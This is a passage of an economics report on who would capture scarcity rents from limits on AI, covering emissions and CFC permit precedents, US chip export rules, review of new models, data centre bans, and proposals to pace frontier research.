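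Steel, cement and other industries that compete with foreign producers kept much of their free allocation, which is now based on benchmarks. The EU multiplies a factory's output by a standard emission rate, set using the most efficient tenth of factories making the same product, so a dirty factory gets fewer permits than it needs. The EU also adjusts the number of permits if output changes substantially. A factory that expects more permits when it produces more has less reason to cut output and raise prices, so benchmarking tends to reduce the windfall from each tonne sold.

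The EU is now phasing out these free permits as well. From January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods become liable for a carbon charge similar to the one European producers face. The schedule the EU adopted in 2023 cuts free allocation for these goods by 2.5% in 2026, rising to 48.5% in 2030, and ends it in 2034.

### How many free permits are enough?

The Spanish estimate allows a rough calculation of how many free permits a power company would need to break even. At a permit price of €20, a company that emits a million tonnes would collect an extra €16 million from customers. Buying every permit would cost it €20 million, leaving a loss of €4 million. Free permits for a fifth of its emissions would cover that loss, but the EU had given power companies almost all of their permits for free.

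In general, a company needs free permits only for the share of its carbon costs that it doesn't pass on to customers. If it passes on 80%, it needs free permits for the other 20%. This leaves out the profit it loses when higher prices reduce its sales.

The AI services example can include that loss if companies make some profit before the cap. Suppose the cheapest unit costs 12 to supply, the 80th costs 20, and costs rise evenly in between. Without a cap the price is 20, as before. Companies with costs below 20 make a profit, and the industry's total profit is 320 a year.

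A cap of 50 again raises the price to 50. The last unit supplied costs 17, so a permit is worth 33 and the 50 permits are worth 1,650. If the companies had to buy them all, they would receive 17 per unit after paying for the permit, down from 20, and would lose the small profit on the 30 units they no longer sell. Their total profit would fall from 320 to 125, a loss of 195. Six free permits, or 12% of the total, would cover that loss.

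The share is this small because customers bear most of the cost. A permit adds 33 to the cost of each unit. Customers pay 30 of that through the higher price, and companies absorb 3. If the state gave away all 50 permits, companies would receive permits worth 1,650 to cover a loss of 195.

Bovenberg and Goulder (2000), in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, found the same pattern in a 13-industry model of the US economy. In the model, moving equipment between industries costs money, so a carbon limit can reduce companies' profits and share prices. But the government could protect the owners of coal, oil and gas companies by giving them only a small percentage of the permits. It could also protect oil refineries and electricity companies without much loss to the economy. Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010) similarly found that less than 15% of the permits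 was generally enough to prevent losses in the most exposed US industries.

Bovenberg and Goulder also tested a more generous form of help, in which the government collects a carbon tax but cuts each industry's other taxes by the amount it pays in carbon tax. This raises the industry's profits above what they would have been with no carbon policy, because its total tax bill stays the same while it recovers most of the carbon tax from its customers.

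These calculations cover only owners' losses. Workers in Bovenberg and Goulder's model can move to another industry at no cost, which coal miners cannot do in practice. Congress authorised $250 million to help workers who lost their jobs because of the 1990 clean air law, but Joskow and Schmalensee report that the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995.

The 12% also depends on how strict the cap is. If the state allowed only 20 units, the companies would need 23% of the permits to break even, because the industry would lose almost all its ordinary profit and there would be fewer permits to share. A cap of 3 units would be close to a ban, and free permits could not fully compensate the companies, because even the full set would be worth only about 254 and they would lose about 320.

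### Ozone-damaging chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to halve CFC production by 1998. To comply, the EPA gave American producers and importers free, tradable rights to sell CFCs in the US, in proportion to their business in 1986. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), DuPont received 46% of these rights, and the five domestic producers together received 96%. DuPont's share was about 139 million kilograms a year, so a price rise of one dollar per kilogram would have been worth $139 million a year to the company if its costs stayed the same.

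In August 1988 EPA officials estimated that CFC makers could gain $7.2 billion in added profits from the quotas, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. The agency was already considering a fee or an auction to recover the money. A DuPont manager replied that the company expected no windfall and that either measure would slow the development of substitutes.

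The Federal Trade Commission's staff disagreed that producers needed the windfall to fund research. They argued that a company will develop a substitute if it expects to profit from it, and can borrow if it lacks cash. They were more concerned that the windfall would discourage this work, because a good substitute would reduce demand for CFCs and so lower the value of the permits. The companies best placed to invent substitutes held nearly all the permits, which gave them a reason to delay. Work on substitutes continued despite this incentive. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra, 1989) records that the company reported spending more than $30 million on alternatives that year.

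The $7.2 billion was a forecast, and the commission's staff listed several reasons why a windfall might be smaller. For example, customers might switch to other products when prices rose, or companies might have to write off equipment they could no longer use. The staff had no evidence on whether these conditions applied to CFCs.

The EPA was unsure whether the law allowed it to hold an auction, but the Department of Justice thought it did. Hembra, speaking for Congress's audit office, told a Senate committee that either an auction or a fee would probably end up in court. If a court struck down an auction that had already replaced the quotas, the US might break its treaty obligations. Hembra suggested that Congress settle the matter by passing a law.

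Congress did so later in 1989 with a tax that took effect in January 1990. According to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, the base rate was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $3.35 in 1993. For most chemicals, the government multiplied this rate by a measure of how much the chemical damaged the ozone layer. Companies reported about $580 million of the tax for 1992 and $757 million for 1993. These sums aren't directly comparable with the $7.2 billion, partly because the tax also covered imported products and chemicals outside the original quotas.

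Boroshok reports two interpretations of the tax. One is that it captured a windfall that would otherwise have gone to the producers, and the other is that it raised prices enough to reduce use of the chemicals further than the treaty required. Which is right depends on the size of the tax, as the earlier example shows. With a constant cost of 20 and 50 free permits, the price was 50, so companies made 30 on each unit.

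A tax of 20 a unit would leave the price at 50, because the cap would still hold sales to 50 units. The state would collect 1,000 and the companies would keep 500. A tax of 40 would push the price to 60 and sales down to 40 units. The companies would make no profit, the state would collect 1,600, and ten permits would go unused.

The Federal Trade Commission's staff had warned that the EPA would find it difficult to set the right fee. An auction avoids this problem because bidders reveal what the rights are worth. But the markets for CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were concentrated, and the staff worried that companies might hoard rights to keep prices high, however the EPA distributed them.

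### What carries over to AI

Like the emissions caps described above, a cap on AI services could make customers pay for permits that companies had received free. This is less certain for a limit on training. A power plant uses up permits with every megawatt-hour it sells, so the permit price becomes part of the cost of each sale. Once a company has trained a model, however, it can serve more customers without using more training permits. It could recover the value of the permits only if the limit left customers with fewer good models to choose from.

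The electricity estimates also come from markets where customers had few alternatives. Power lines limit how far electricity can travel, and suppliers outside the EU's carbon market could deliver little of it. AI customers can buy from a foreign company over the internet or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers.

Suppose such a rival, like the foreign supplier in the earlier example, offers an equally good service at a fixed price. The capped companies have the same rising costs as before and sell 50 units.

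| Rival's price | Price the capped companies can charge | Value of all 50 permits | Share of permits needed to cover their loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 50 | 1,650 | 12% |
| 30 | 30 | 650 | 30% |
| 22 | 22 | 250 | 78% |
| 20 | 20 | 150 | More than 100% |

The companies lose 195 in each case if they have to buy the permits, but the permits are worth less when customers can go elsewhere. If the rival matches the original price of 20, the companies lose money even if they receive every permit free. The 15% found for American industries could therefore be much too low for AI companies. Customers who need the most capable models may not accept a weaker substitute, which would help the capped companies while their lead lasted. But a limit that slowed only those companies would give their rivals time to catch up.

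In this respect AI companies are more like European steelmakers, which also face foreign competition, than like power companies. Governments could try a charge similar to the EU's import charge on AI services bought from abroad, but they would find it harder to charge for an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded.

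## Which limits on AI exist or are proposed, and who would hold the rights?

By December 2026 no country had capped AI development overall, but American authorities controlled some things developers need: permission to export chips, sites for data centres and, less formally, consent to release the most capable models. Most newer proposals would instead limit the research that improves models.

Who would profit from a limit on AI depends largely on what the rule makes scarce, who first gets the right to it, whether the holder can sell that right, and who receives any money paid.

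### Government review of new models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computer systems. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) tests the hacking abilities of AI models on a classified benchmark and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their defences.

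Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't set a date by which the public must get the model, though many people took the order to mean a 30-day review before public release. The trusted partners could in principle have the model to themselves indefinitely.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, likewise describes a voluntary scheme that stops short of licensing, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that a president cannot create a mandatory licence by executive order unless Congress has already passed a law that allows it.

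Critics reply that companies have little real choice. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public for 19 days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company would treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

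The critics are right about those weeks, because the government did decide when the public could use both companies' models. It's less clear that the order itself gave officials this power. The export controls rest on separate legal authority, and the Center for American Progress accepts that using them against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The rent also depends less on a limit's legal label than on how the government treats different companies. If every developer waits 30 days to release its model, developers lose a month of sales and customers wait a month, but no right becomes scarce. A rent appears when officials hold back one company and not another. During the 19 days when Anthropic's best models were unavailable, for example, its customers had a reason to buy from its competitors.

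Trusted partners get a more dependable advantage. A bank with early access can find and fix flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool, and a security company can build products before its competitors do. Neither pays the government for this head start. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, and that the government had published no criteria for joining them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends published criteria. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

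The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration also would not disclose who had seen it. Officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August but, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown.

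Knowing secret rules is worth money because a developer that knows where the threshold lies can plan its releases around it, while a competitor has to guess. De Mooy would reduce this advantage by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and limiting how long a review can take. Developers could release their models if the government hadn't decided by the deadline. They could also appeal.

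In September the White House and six AI companies signed a separate accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments don't restrict how much AI anyone may develop, so they create no scarcity rent.

### Chip exports

The most explicit quotas on AI so far applied to chips, but no company had to comply with them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world in a regulation known as the diffusion rule.

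The rule let 18 close allies buy chips freely and kept China, Russia and some other countries cut off. About 120 countries in between, including India and Brazil, each got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027 combined. A country could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington.

Large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could get around the quotas. A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a special status that let it place up to 7% of its total AI computing power in any one of the 120 countries without counting against that country's quota. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in India, more than the basic quota for the whole country. A company with this status could place no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the United States and the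 allied countries, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000, and buyers in a country that has used up its quota would pay $40,000. The right to import one more chip is then worth $10,000. A buyer with a licence could not sell it, but a cloud company with the special status could profit from the shortage by renting out its chips to local customers at higher prices. The rule did not charge for any of these rights, so the US government would have collected none of the $10,000.

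On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. It has since relied more on licences for particular sales. In November 2025, for example, it let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Such permissions are licences in the sense used earlier, but they also limit the quantity.

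Sales to China have a quota too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications to sell chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 there, which it had generally refused before. A seller may send Chinese customers at most half as many units of a given product as it supplies to American customers. The right to sell goes first to the chip company, which can't transfer it, and the US government takes a 25% cut.

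### Bans on new data centres

In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, barred new data centres for a year. Many other American towns and counties have paused or refused them, usually because residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. A ban that spares existing sites makes them more valuable, even though these local governments weren't trying to ration AI. The air-quality standard in Ellerman's example had the same effect on old facilities.

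Suppose a ban raises the rent for data centre space from $150 to $180 a month for each kilowatt of power. The owner of a 50-megawatt site then collects an extra $1.5 million a month without doing anything. The site's planning permission and grid connection work like a permit, even though nobody issued the owner one. The owner can sell them with the building, and an AI company that wants to expand in the area has to buy or rent from somebody who already has them.

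One town's ban probably has little effect on rents, because a developer can build in the next county, but a ban across a whole market has more. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and in the following years rents there were among the highest in the world, though expensive land and electricity also contributed. When approvals resumed, the government awarded about 80 megawatts in 2023 to four applicants, including Microsoft. It chose them on criteria such as energy efficiency instead of selling the capacity to the highest bidder, so the winners received the scarcity value of the new sites.

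### Caps on research

Several proposals from 2026 would let companies buy as many chips as they like but restrict how they use them. They aim to slow the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it, which is called pacing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that each company uses to make models more capable. This share includes compute used to train new models, test better algorithms, generate data, and run existing models to help with any of these.

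Companies would log every job on their chips and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. After the change, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%, while more compute also goes to safety research and monitoring for misuse.

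In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

A cap like this makes research compute scarce inside each company. Each company's allowance grows with its total number of chips, so there is no fixed number of permits. With a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for capabilities research, and one with a million could use 150,000. To use one more chip for research, a company at the cap needs about 6.7 more chips in total and has to find other work for about 5.7 of them.

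This adds to the cost of research even though the state charges nothing. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to run, and extra chips serving customers earn only $1.80 an hour. The company loses 20 cents an hour on each of the 5.7 customer chips, or about $1.13 in total, so one more chip for research costs it about $3.13 an hour.

The cap also differs from the limit in the worked example, which reduced sales of AI services. The cap would leave companies with more compute for serving customers, so today's services might become cheaper, but customers would wait longer for better models.

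Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had proposed a similar rule in August in *How to pace the US frontier*, using minimum shares. Each company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. The later proposal would allow three times as much.

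Safety research can also make models more capable, so an auditor may struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues would therefore require companies to publish all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company has less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work if its competitors can read the results. The government would measure how capable the leading models had become and adjust the shares accordingly.

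Lifland and colleagues describe three other options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A more ambitious option would cap the risk that each company creates, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. They prefer the risk cap in principle because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but they warn that risk assessments are subjective and that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse them.

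The remaining option would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until some months after it finished training, perhaps nine.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a shorter version of this delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve future frontier models until a waiting period ended. This period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

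Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the idea of a wait but wants a longer one. Lifland's modelling suggests that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer far too small.

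The scarce resource in this case is the use of the newest models as research tools. Each developer regains that use of its own model for free when the wait ends. In the meantime, it could presumably sell customers access to the model for other purposes. A competitor couldn't get ahead by renting the model, because the proposed wording restricts how anyone may use it.

Developers could not buy shorter waits from one another. But if the agency could lengthen the wait for one model and not another, a favourable decision would be valuable in the same way as a licence. Amodei would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative procedure. Lifland supports this power despite expecting disputes over how risky a model is.

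### Tradable permits for training

The proposal closest to an emissions market is Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026. It would cap the total compute available for high-risk training runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits, measured in units of compute. Inspectors would audit companies at random, and penalties would rise for repeated or serious violations. Some of the revenue from permit auctions could pay for AI auditing and safety work in countries that lack it.

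The number of permits a company needs would also depend on how risky independent evaluators judge it to be. Suppose two developers each plan a training run of 100 units. The one with strong safeguards has a risk multiplier of 0.8 and needs 80 permits, while the other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the first developer's safeguards save it $70 million. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to invest in safety, and also to lobby the people who set the multipliers.

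With risk weights, the cap also limits risk as the evaluators measure it, so total compute can rise when companies' ratings improve. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits, companies with a multiplier of 0.8 could use 1,250 units of compute between them, while companies with a multiplier of 1.5 could use only 667. To keep total compute fixed, the regulator would have to adjust the number of permits or the multipliers as ratings changed.

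Other permit schemes would distribute the rights differently. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* would give permits away, while Plan A, an international agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, would auction them.

### A federal licence

Congress could also require frontier developers to hold a licence. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Like the safety test described earlier, a licence creates no scarcity rent if every company that passes a test gets one. If the body approves only a few companies, or takes much longer over some applications than others, the companies that hold a licence can earn a rent.

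The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. These safeguards would make it harder for officials to grant licences as favours, but they wouldn't change who keeps the rent if officials have a sound reason to approve only a few companies.

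### The limits compared

The table describes each limit as its rules or proposal stood by December 2026, except for the diffusion rule, which it describes as written.

| Limit | What becomes scarce | Who gets the right first | Can the holder sell it? | Who gets any money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to new models, and permission to release them if officials hold some back | Trusted partners and the developers that officials clear | No | Partners and cleared developers |
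| Diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Advanced chips in about 120 countries | Licensed buyers and approved cloud companies | No, but cloud companies could rent out chips | Chip sellers, licensed buyers or cloud companies |
| Current chip licences | Permission for particular exports | Chip companies and named foreign buyers | No | Sellers and buyers, with a cut of China sales for the US government |
| Local data centre bans | Approved sites with a power supply | Owners of existing sites | Yes, with the site | Site owners |
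| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Compute for capabilities research | Each developer, in proportion to its total compute | No | Developers |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Compute for capabilities research | Each developer, in proportion to its total compute | No | Developers |
| Waiting period | Use of the newest models for AI research | Each developer, once the wait ends | No | Developers |
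| Risk-weighted permits | Compute for high-risk training | Companies that buy permits at auction | Yes | The public body that runs the auction |
| Federal licence | Permission to develop or release a model | Companies the agency approves | Usually not | Licensed companies, if the agency approves few |

### Rents without a price

Of these limits, only the risk-weighted permits would have a market price. The research caps and the waiting period apply to each company separately, so any rent would be part of the company's ordinary profits. When Congress gave American power companies sulphur permits, anyone could estimate the gift's value by multiplying the number of permits by their market price. Nobody outside an AI company could do the same calculation for a 15% cap.

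Suppose one developer would pay up to $9 for another chip-hour of research and a second would pay only $3. If they could trade, the second would sell some of its allowance to the first for between $3 and $9 per chip-hour, and the government could learn from that price how much the limit was worth to them. With separate caps, the first developer can't buy the chip-hour, and the government never learns that it would have paid up to $9.

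A good reason to forbid such trades is that the danger from AI research may depend heavily on who does it. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage whichever company emits it, so trading carbon permits doesn't add to the harm. If the most advanced AI developer bought up everyone else's allowance, total research would stay the same but the most capable model could improve faster. Christoph's risk weights would help only if they made permits for the most dangerous work expensive enough.

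Companies might also trade research rights through acquisitions. Under a 15% cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for capabilities research. If it bought a cloud company with 200,000 chips that did no research, it could use 45,000, unless the law prevented this. The price of the cloud company would then include some of the value of the right to do research, which would be hard to separate from the value of its buildings, chips and customers.

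A government that wanted to tax the hidden rent would face the same difficulty. It could compare profits before and after the limit, but a rise might also come from cheaper chips, a better model or weaker competition.

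## Where in the AI supply chain would the rent end up?

A cap on AI chips could enrich different companies from a cap on AI services, even if both reduced the use of AI equally, because several industries contribute to an AI service before it reaches a customer. Companies such as South Korea's SK hynix make memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes processors designed by companies such as Nvidia. Nvidia combines the processors with memory and sells the finished AI chips. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out, and AI developers use them to train models and serve customers. A few companies, including Google, do several of these jobs.

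### The holder of the right collects the rent

In the earlier example, demand for AI services was P = 100 − Q and each unit cost 20 to supply. Suppose each unit needs one chip, which costs 10 to make. The cloud company spends another 4 on buildings and electricity, and the developer spends 6 on everything else. Companies compete at every stage, so without a cap nobody earns more than a normal return.

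A cap of 50 units at any stage raises the price of AI services to 50 per unit. If chip makers hold the 50 rights, they can charge 40 for a chip that costs them 10, and the cloud company and the developer add their own costs. If developers hold the rights, chip makers still have to compete for their orders, so a chip sells for 10 and the developers keep the other 30.

| Who holds the 50 rights | Price of a chip | Price of computing | Price of AI services | Who collects the 1,500 |
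|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no cap) | 10 | 14 | 20 | No rent |
| Chip makers | 40 | 44 | 50 | Chip makers |
| Cloud companies | 10 | 44 | 50 | Cloud companies |
| Developers | 10 | 14 | 50 | Developers |

The rent goes to whoever holds the rights at the capped stage, and companies that supply that stage usually lose sales. When developers hold the rights, chip makers sell 50 chips instead of 80.

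This rule assumes that the suppliers compete. Suppose a single company designs all the chips. Without a cap, its highest possible profit is 1,600, from selling 40 chips at 50 each. If the state then gives developers 30 permits, the price of AI services rises to 70. A developer spends 10 on everything except the chip, so it would pay up to 60 for one. The designer can charge 60 and make a profit of 1,500, which leaves the permits worthless.

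Nvidia has competitors, but it may be strong enough to take part of a developer's rent in this way. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so the direct cost of its products was only about a quarter of its revenue.

### Who profits from today's chip shortage

AI chips are scarce because factories can't make enough of them, not because any law limits how many the world may produce. TechNode (2026) reported in June that TSMC could not meet demand for its 3-nanometre manufacturing process, which most new AI chips use, even after raising output to at least 160,000 silicon wafers a month. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected TSMC to fall short for two years, because it must build new factory space before it can install more machines.

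TSMC has kept its prices below the level at which demand would match supply, and has chosen which customers to serve. Chiam and colleagues call it a kingmaker. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of its 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, largely by displacing chips for phones and personal computers. Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* relays a report that TSMC puts loyal, long-term customers first, and names Apple and Nvidia as likely beneficiaries.

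Nvidia also seems to charge less than it could. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) studied Nvidia's Vera Rubin system before its launch. At Nvidia's planned price, a cloud company would need to charge $4.92 an hour for each chip to earn its usual return. Developers training models would pay up to $12.25 before the previous generation became a better deal, or $9.63 on a more cautious estimate. The difference comes to between $41,000 and $64,000 a year for a chip in constant use. The cloud company gets most of that money if it charges close to the most a developer would pay, and the developer keeps most of it if the rental price stays near $4.92.

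Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia and TSMC hold back on prices to avoid attention from competition authorities and to discourage customers from finding other suppliers. They also think Nvidia would happily pay TSMC more for wafers if that shut out competitors with less money. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that both companies want the market to grow so they can earn more from it later.

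The two analyses, both from May 2026, disagree about who was getting the rents. Garicano and Saa-Requejo thought they were going to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. Nishball and colleagues thought they were going to AI developers, cloud companies and the memory makers. These views are partly compatible, since a supplier can make an enormous profit while its customers also profit.

Later accounts suggest that more of the rent goes to suppliers. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, and 80% of it was operating profit, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, Fortune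 reported in November. Developers may still get some of the rent despite such losses. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's margin on serving customers at over 70%, and a developer with a high margin can still make a loss if it spends heavily on research.

Memory makers have clearly gained. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

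The suppliers have also begun to charge more. Shilov reported in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) that TSMC planned to raise its prices for advanced chips by 5% to 10% in 2027. Customers who wanted more capacity for AI and similar chips than they had first ordered would pay another 10% to 15%. That surcharge is a step towards allocating the last wafers by price. A TSMC spokesperson called the increases "not opportunistic", according to Sohail in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (2026). By October, the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly, according to Chen in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026).

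Nvidia expected its gross margin to slip to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led the company to revise its prices for the next financial year. Some of Nvidia's profit may therefore be moving to its suppliers.

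These profits come from a physical shortage and market power, so they are not scarcity rents in the narrow sense. They still suggest how a cap might work, because a company that holds a valuable right may choose not to charge customers the right's full value. If TSMC received free production quotas and kept its prices down, its favoured customers would collect part of the rent.

### A cap on chip production

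Production quotas given out for free would enrich the chip makers that held them, but other companies in the supply chain could lose. If the quota limited wafers and TSMC held it, Nvidia and its competitors would have to bid for TSMC's capacity. If the quota limited finished chips and Nvidia held it, TSMC and SK hynix would lose orders. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, would probably lose in both cases, because TSMC would have less reason to build factories.

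It also matters what the quota counts. If it limits the number of chips a company may sell, the company has a reason to make each one as powerful as possible, and more powerful chips usually need more memory. Memory makers might then lose much less than one would expect from the fall in the number of chips.

Anyone who already owned chips would also gain, because customers who couldn't get new ones would pay more to rent old ones. The current shortage has had this effect. Nishball and colleagues report that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's older H100 chips had risen 40% from its low point in October 2025.

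### A cap on training compute

If developers receive free training permits, the rent goes to them. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and a developer would pay up to $9 for one more hour of training. A permit for that hour is worth $7. Developers can recover such sums from customers only if the cap leaves them fewer good models to choose from.

Chip suppliers would earn less. If training used 40% of all AI chips and the cap halved that use, demand for chips would fall by 20% unless other customers bought them instead. During a shortage they would, because many customers can't get enough computing power. Suppliers would then sell as many chips as before, but at lower prices.

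If AI training were suddenly capped, existing contracts would determine which supplier suffered first. SK hynix has already committed more than half its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 in long-term agreements. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) counts 14 major customers among the buyers. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers had reached $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer. If those contracts held, Nvidia could be left paying for parts it no longer needed, while the memory makers stayed busy for a time.

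### A cap on the research share

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would free chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Suppose a chip shortage limits sales of AI services to 30 units, which raises the price to 70. If companies moved that much compute to serving customers, they could sell about 80 units, and the price would fall to 20, the cost of providing each unit. The companies would lose the 1,500 they had earned from the shortage. A real fall in price would probably be smaller, since companies would need time to adjust and demand is growing quickly.

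The cap could nevertheless benefit chip suppliers, because each chip a developer buys would bring with it the right to do a little more research. Under a 15% cap, an extra chip adds 0.15 of a chip to research and 0.85 to serving customers. If an hour of research is worth $9 and an hour of serving customers earns $1.80, the extra chip is worth

0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 1.80 = $2.88 an hour.

If the chip costs only $2 an hour, developers will compete to buy more. A supplier that can't increase production could then raise its price by the other 88 cents. But if extra compute reduced earnings from customers to 50 cents an hour, the chip would be worth only about $1.78 an hour and developers would buy fewer.

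Low prices for customers might not last either. Some research makes models cheaper to run. Nishball and colleagues, for example, show that software changes alone raised one Nvidia chip's output about fourteenfold. If the cap slowed this kind of work, AI services could eventually cost more than they would have without the cap.

### A delay before release

A compulsory wait before release gives a company already on the market more time without a better competitor. Suppose company A releases the best available model on 1 January and company B has a better one ready on 1 April. Without a rule, A leads for 90 days. If a 90-day wait takes effect in February, B can't release its model until 30 June, and A leads for 180 days. If A makes $10 million in extra profit each day it leads, the rule is worth $900 million to A.

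This benefit comes only once. If A finishes its next model on 1 September, it must also wait 90 days, until 30 November. B therefore leads for 153 days, the same as without the rule. When the wait is the same for everyone, the gain goes to whichever company is ahead when the rule begins. A company with no model on the market has to pay its staff and chip bills for 90 days without any sales.

Amodei's proposed waiting period works differently, because it restricts the use of a new model in AI research and not its sale to customers.

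### Profiting from a cheaper race

A limit on research can raise developers' profits without raising any price. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, such as the profit from being first to automate some kind of work. Each spends 40 on research and has an even chance of winning, so each expects a profit of 50 − 40 = 10. If a rule caps each developer's spending at 10, the odds stay even and each expects 50 − 10 = 40.

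Neither company would cut its spending alone. If one spent 10 against its rival's 40, it might win only one time in ten, and its expected gain would be zero. Competition law would probably also forbid the companies from agreeing between themselves to spend less.

Each developer's gain of 30 comes entirely from the 60 that the developers no longer spend on research. Customers pay no more than before, so the gain is not a scarcity rent. Much of the 60 would have gone to chip suppliers, cloud companies and researchers. The limit could also make the prize less valuable by delaying it. If the prize fell to 60, each developer would expect 20, which is still more than the 10 it expected without the limit.

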